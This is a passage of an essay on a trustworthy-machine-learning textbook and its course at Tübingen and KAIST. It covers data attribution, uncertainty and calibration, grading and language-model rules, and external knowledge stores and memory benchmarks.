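The warm day helped and the cold day hurt. The estimates are slightly off because the slope changes during each step, and smaller steps would make them more accurate.

Mucsányi and colleagues also compare the methods on the practical task of finding mislabelled digits. A mislabelled picture has few others like it, so its influence on its own loss is unusually large. TracIn ranked mislabelled pictures above correctly labelled ones 99.7% of the time and took 42 seconds, while a version of influence functions did so 98.9% of the time and took 4,900 seconds. But a method that compressed the gradients at random and ignored curvature reached 98.6% in under two seconds,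 so success at this task is weak evidence that a method measures influence accurately.

### Noise in the attributions

A deeper problem with leaving out one example and retraining is that two training runs differ even if nobody removes anything, because networks start from random parameters and are trained on data in random order. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, published a few months before the book, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how much this matters. They trained small networks with and without each example, collecting 50 versions of the model for each case. They tested whether the example's effect stood out from the random variation for 135,000 pairs of training and test pictures of digits and 250,000 such pairs of everyday objects.

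It mostly did not. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call an effect real, but the average p-values were 0.331 for digits and 0.692 for objects. When every run on the digits started from the same parameters and only the order of the data varied, the average fell to 0.025. It rose again to 0.370 with one more layer in the network and to 0.786 with a vision transformer, a more complex architecture.

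A high p-value can also mean that an example has almost no effect, which is likely for most pairs. However, the test compares each of the 50 models trained with an example to each of the 50 trained without it and treats all 2,500 comparisons as independent, which makes effects look more certain than they are. The datasets were also tiny, with 150 training digits and 500 objects, and a single example should matter more in them than in a dataset of millions.

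Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a stable effect, and they advise people to trust attributions only for those. Finding such pairs takes many training runs, which influence functions were meant to avoid. The fast methods may help somewhat, since most of them indicated which pairs were noisy in the digit experiment, even though their average scores did not correlate with the effects of real retraining.

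### What practitioners want from attribution

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed ten people between June and September 2023. The interviewees built or used machine learning, mostly in fields such as healthcare and recruitment, and none used training data attribution. The researchers recruited from their own contacts, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common this is, but the interviewees' reasons are informative.

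Developers spent much of their time fixing data and liked the idea of a tool for it. One doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and wanted to see relevant collections of data instead. A doctor was interested in seeing similar past cases to judge how far to trust a prediction, but said that long exchanges with the system were "absolutely unrealistic" for lack of time. The same doctor complained that heat maps on lung scans showed where the model had found a collapsed area but not why the area wasn't fluid. The doctor was asking for a contrast between two diagnoses, and Mucsányi and colleagues list contrast among the properties of a good explanation.

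Nguyen and Oh later asked instead whether anything in the training data resembles what the model wrote. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data. For each output, they retrieved the 100 closest passages from that data and scored how similar they were in meaning. They divided this score by the typical score for human writing outside the training data, so a result of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as new human text is.

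SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human document, and higher when it wrote without any context. Among answers marked correct, those from models trained to follow instructions were usually less similar to the training data than those from the original models. Davydov and colleagues compared only correct answers because nonsense is also novel, but they seem to have marked at least one wrong answer as correct. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the original model answered that it is harmless and scored 4.88, while the instruction-trained model warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The researchers marked both correct, although the reference answer is that gum passes through. Some of the added novelty may therefore come from errors.

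Similarity also does not show that a passage caused the output. Mucsányi and colleagues hoped in their book that attribution could identify the artists behind a generated image, but the later paper warns against using its scores for claims about provenance or copyright.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole sets of examples, which is closer to what the sceptical developer wanted. A set scores highly if removing it would make the model much less certain of its answer. Computing this score requires a good measure of uncertainty, the subject of the book's fourth chapter.

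### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. It exists when an input has several plausible labels, so P(Y|X) is spread over more than one label. An ImageNet photograph labelled "desk" might also show a monitor and a coffee mug, which are also ImageNet categories. More photographs of the same kind will not show which label is right.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. It exists when several models fit the training data equally well but make different predictions on other inputs, and suitable new data can remove it. Distinguishing it from other kinds of uncertainty therefore lets a developer judge whether collecting more data is worth the money.

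A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Mucsányi and colleagues apply this to the diagonal dataset of coloured shapes, where they expect the models to agree on familiar combinations and disagree on new ones. But their chapter on generalization reports that networks trained on such data mostly classified by colour, and models that share this shortcut will all make the same confident prediction for a new combination such as a red triangle. The book does mention training the models to differ from each other, which seems essential here.

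### Rewarding honest probabilities

A model that reports its confidence needs a reason to report it truthfully. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q of rain and receives log q if it rains and log(1 − q) if it does not. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If that probability is 75%, a forecaster who says 75% expects a score of −0.562 (using natural logarithms), while one who says 90% expects −0.655.

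The standard loss for training classifiers is the negative of this kind of score, so ordinary training already rewards accurate probabilities, but only on the training examples. A network can still be badly overconfident on new ones.

Calibration checks for this. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 are correct. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into M bins by confidence and averages such gaps, weighting each bin B_m by its share of the n answers:

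ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

If those 100 answers are the whole test, the ECE is 0.15. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the ECE falls to 0.075, although the model is still as overconfident on the first 100.

A model can also get a perfect ECE with confidence values that are of little use. Suppose 50 of the original 100 questions were easy and the model got them all right, while the other 50 were coin flips and it got 25. If it reports 75% for every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. Reporting 100% on the easy questions and 50% on the others also gives an ECE of zero and is far more useful. The logarithmic score separates the two, giving −0.562 per answer for the first and −0.347 for the second. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend scores of this kind for that reason, though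 they acknowledge that such scores are harder to interpret and mix calibration with accuracy.

### Separating the two kinds in practice

In one method from the book, several models each predict a number and a variance for it. The average of these variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance among the predicted numbers estimates epistemic uncertainty. If three models put a car 10, 12 and 14 metres away, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is about 2.7.

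The arithmetic always produces two numbers, but they may not measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, three of the book's authors, tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They reimplemented a wide range of methods and ran them on ImageNet, with separate tasks for different kinds of uncertainty. No method produced a pair of estimates that each tracked only one source of uncertainty. Performance was levelling off on the general task of predicting whether an answer is correct, while the specialized tasks remained harder. They advise choosing an estimator for the specific task, so a developer deciding whether to buy more data should not assume that a number labelled "epistemic" shows whether more data would help.

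The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what a system is allowed to do. The book counts missing information as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data cannot reduce. Yet in one of its examples, a product-search app that receives a blurry photograph asks the user for another. A language model that receives an ambiguous question can also ask what the user meant, and the reply may remove uncertainty that more training could not.

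Language models raise a further difficulty for calibration because they assign probabilities to wordings, whereas a classifier assigns one probability to each category. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer, but the probability is split between them, so a low probability for either wording does not necessarily indicate uncertainty about the fact.

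## How the course has used the book, 2022 to 2026

Cue selection, attribution and epistemic uncertainty were lecture titles at Tübingen before they became parts of the textbook. On the University of Tübingen's 2022 course page, Oh's group said the course aimed to teach students to read research on trustworthy machine learning critically, implement its basic methods and start their own research. Students needed university mathematics, experience with Python and the deep-learning library PyTorch, and a pass in a deep learning course or its equivalent. Tübingen's module catalogue has no formal entry requirement but lists much the same expected knowledge. The workload is 180 hours, including 60 in class.

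### Lectures and reading

The 90-minute lectures were held on Fridays. After the introductory lecture, three lectures covered OOD generalization, one covered both OOD generalization and explainability, three covered explainability alone, and three covered uncertainty. The twelfth and last lecture covered the exam, "final topics" and the group's research. Videos of every lecture except the first are public.

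Evaluation had no lecture of its own and appeared in the titles of two others, one on attribution and one on uncertainty. But the reading list included twelve papers on evaluation, compared with eight on OOD generalization. Seven of the twelve are among the nine examples of evaluation failures that Mucsányi and colleagues later listed in their book. One of these is about metric learning, which trains a network to place similar pictures close together. Papers in that field had reported steady gains for more than four years, but a comparison that tuned all the methods equally found almost no difference between the newest and the oldest.

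Mucsányi and colleagues give another example from metric learning that suits the aim of critical reading. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* credited a new loss function with a score of 72.7, against 69.5 for the best earlier method. The book reprints the results with an added column showing which network each method used. The new loss was used with ResNet-50 and the earlier methods with older networks, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gain came from the loss.

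### How Tübingen graded the course

To enrol in 2022, a student had to submit an individual entry exercise within a week of the first lecture and score at least 30% on it. Oh's group wanted to admit motivated students and let them find out whether they were ready. Three group exercises followed. Students who averaged at least 60% on these could take the written exam, and they needed 50% on the exam to pass the course. The exercises then added a bonus to the exam score. If E is the exercise average in percent, the formula was

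bonus = (E − 60) / 40 × 20 points

For winter 2023/24, the group replaced the 20 with 10, according to the University of Tübingen's 2023 page. A student with 80% on the exercises and 70 on the exam would have earned 10 extra points in the first year, for a final score of 80, and 5 in the second, for a final score of 75. In both years, a student with 45 on the exam would have failed regardless of the exercises.

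The group gave no reason for the cut. This edition was the first to begin after the release of ChatGPT and the first with rules on language models, so worries about homework may have played a part. Another possible reason is that a bonus for group work also rewards members who contributed little.

### The book as a companion

Since the second course, Oh's group has told students that the book will be useful but won't cover newly added topics, because the group updates the lectures every year. Scalable Trustworthy AI (2024) repeated this note for the third course, in winter 2024/25, and kept the same grading rules. The note has hardly changed since, and the KAIST course page for spring 2026 still calls the book "last year's course materials", although the materials come from the winter of 2022/23.

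The authors have not revised the text to keep up. As of January 2026, the book's online record listed only the version of 12 October 2023.

Mucsányi and colleagues wrote the book so that readers could use it without the lectures. Definitions appear in boxes, and other boxes, headed "Additional Information", hold material that a reader can skip. The book also includes code snippets and an appendix that reviews the calculus with worked exercises. In one exercise, the reader shows that the gradient of ‖x‖², the squared length of a vector x, is 2x. The squared length is x₁² + … + xₙ², and only the term xᵢ² depends on xᵢ, so the derivative with respect to xᵢ is 2xᵢ. A student who finds this hard will struggle with the derivation of influence functions.

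Some of the book's advice is for people starting research. Oh and colleagues suggest that anyone entering a new field first look for a paper that compares its methods fairly. If there is none, the newcomer can write one, trust the benchmark if the task is simple, or stay out of the field until someone else has written one. To choose a model's settings, the book recommends trying random combinations within sensible ranges, with the same number of attempts for every method. Its argument is that only a few settings usually matter, and random trials explore those few well even when nobody knows which they are. Such advice needs little updating, which helps explain how a text from 2023 can still serve a course in 2026.

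No easily found syllabus, review or paper from outside Oh's group describes teaching with the book. Anyone can download it, though, so it may have many readers who leave no record.

### From Tübingen to KAIST

Oh moved his group from Tübingen to KAIST in 2026, and the course ran there that spring with different grading. Participation counted for 20%, assignments for 40% and a final presentation for 40%.

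| | Winter 2022/23 | Winter 2023/24 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures on generalization | 3, and part of another | 3, and parts of two others | 3 |
| Lectures on explainability | 3, and part of another | 3, and part of another | 3 |
| Lectures on uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Main assessment | Written exam | Written exam | Assignments and presentation |
| Gain in final score if the exercise average rises from 80% to 100% | 10 points | 5 points | 8 points |

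The lecture counts are only roughly comparable, because the weekly slot at KAIST is three hours long. Evaluation still has no lecture of its own, although one meeting is set aside for unspecified "advanced topics".

Assignments affect the final score more at KAIST than they did in 2023/24, but less than in the first year. Losing the written exam is the bigger change, because an exam can check what each student understands across the whole course. A project presentation is closer to the aim of starting research, but a student can present one topic well and know little about the other two.

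The course description has changed too. The KAIST version drops the clause about unfair treatment of demographic groups, which both Tübingen pages had included. None of the lecture schedules listed fairness, so the new description reflects the course more accurately. It instead mentions that foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) struggle with new combinations of concepts, a problem Uselis, Dittadi and Oh studied in 2025. It also opens with a stronger version of the book's economic argument, that without trust AI "cannot transform our means of production".

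### Rules for language models

In 2023, students could use language models for exercises if they named the models and marked the text or code that came from them. Oh's group also asked students to check the output rigorously, add their own ideas, and not use a language model as their main way to verify claims.

The 2026 rules still allow language models but no longer require students to disclose their use. Students are now solely responsible for whatever they submit. Oh's group threatens heavy penalties for false statements, unsound citations, plagiarism and "AI slop", which it defines as low-effort, generic output. Students must also be ready to explain their work at any time, and if they can't, the group will treat that as evidence of misconduct.

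This is easier to enforce than disclosure. A lecturer can rarely prove that a student failed to mention ChatGPT, but can ask why a line of code is there. A student could still study a model's solution until they could defend it, so a good answer does not prove that they wrote the line. That may be good enough for a course that aims at understanding. The rule against very similar creative work is riskier for honest students. The group itself warns that AI produces similar outputs across sessions and model families, so two students who never spoke could be suspected of copying.

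Mucsányi and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT proposed the book's closing statement, which begins "Let us harness the power of machine learning to make a difference". The statement would comply more easily with the older rule than with the newer one.

### Keeping knowledge outside the model

Just before that statement, the authors say their own hope for the field is that simple methods with new kinds of data, such as their "How" data, will bring the biggest gains. They estimate that a large dataset would initially cost between €10,000 and €10 million, but expect it to be useful to everyone once it exists.

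By 2026 the group's priority had shifted to its plan to keep knowledge in editable modules outside the model, which Scalable Trustworthy AI calls "Knowledge-Intelligence Separation". Today's language models store facts in the same parameters they use for reasoning. The group connects this to false statements, leaks of private information, trouble learning new things after training, and difficulty removing a fact when the law requires it.

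The group compares its plan to the separation of code from data in software. A payroll program does not need rewriting when an employee moves house, because the address is in a database. If a language model worked this way, a company could adapt it by supplying its own store of facts, and a hospital could delete a patient's details without retraining the model. The system could also record which entry it used for each answer, whereas influence functions only estimate how much each training example contributed. That record would show where a fact came from, but not why the model looked it up or how it reasoned from it.

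The programme takes up privacy, a subject that the book left out. In the abstract of his talk for KAIST's *AI EXPO KOREA 2026* (2026), Oh names privacy and security as one of three barriers to using AI in private settings. The other two are communicating human intentions to a machine and communicating a machine's decisions to people. The programme does not replace the book's plan for "How" data, because editing a stored fact about trains would not stop an image classifier from relying on rails.

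Researchers at Cornell University have shown that part of the separation can work. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, trained small language models to look facts up instead of memorizing them. Software first marks the facts in the training text, such as "Warsaw" in a sentence about where Marie Curie was born. The usual training loss then skips the marked words:

L = −Σ_(t∉M) log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

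Here x_t is the word or word fragment at position t, p is the probability the model gives it based on the preceding text, and M is the set of marked positions. The loss leaves out "Warsaw", so training does not directly reward the model for predicting it. The model instead learns to produce a signal where a fact is needed. The system uses the network's internal vector at that point as a search query and inserts the closest match from the store before the model continues. A second term in the loss trains the query to resemble the vector for a question like "Where was Marie Curie born?"

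The models predicted text better than ordinary ones of the same size trained on the same data. On a test of short factual questions, one with 360 million parameters scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The store held about 240 million entries from Wikipedia alone, so this is strong evidence that a small model can use a large store. The test gives little evidence about whether the model can reason well with what it finds.

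A test from Oh's group suggests that this is the harder part. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) examines six systems that give an AI assistant a lasting memory of its conversations. Jung was a tutor on the KAIST course and Rubinstein co-wrote the book, though they do not present the test as part of the programme. In one task, a user says they would switch to a certain medicine if they developed high blood pressure, and later reports that they have it. The assistant should then name the new medicine. In another task, one fact changes and a second fact depends on it, but no rule gives the second fact's new value, so the assistant should say that the value is uncertain.

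The six systems averaged 3% on the first task, 1% on the second, and 17% on a task in which the user asked the assistant to forget something. To get credit on that task, a system had to report the fact before the request and stop reporting it afterwards. Deleting an entry directly from a store should be more reliable than asking in conversation, but it leaves other entries from which the fact can be inferred, such as a prescription that reveals a deleted diagnosis.

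External storage is not the only cause of the failures. All six systems used GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 3% and 4% on the two dependency tasks when given the entire conversation without a memory system. The tasks are solvable, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across the whole test when Jung and colleagues gave it only the relevant facts. Opus also produced the largest improvement when it managed a memory system that kept its notes in a single file. When a fact changed, Opus immediately worked out the consequences and wrote them into the file, so the answer was there when the user asked. This closed only part of the gap and cost about 70 times as much as the basic version. An address in a payroll database is easy to change because little else depends on it, but more depends on many of the facts that people tell an assistant.
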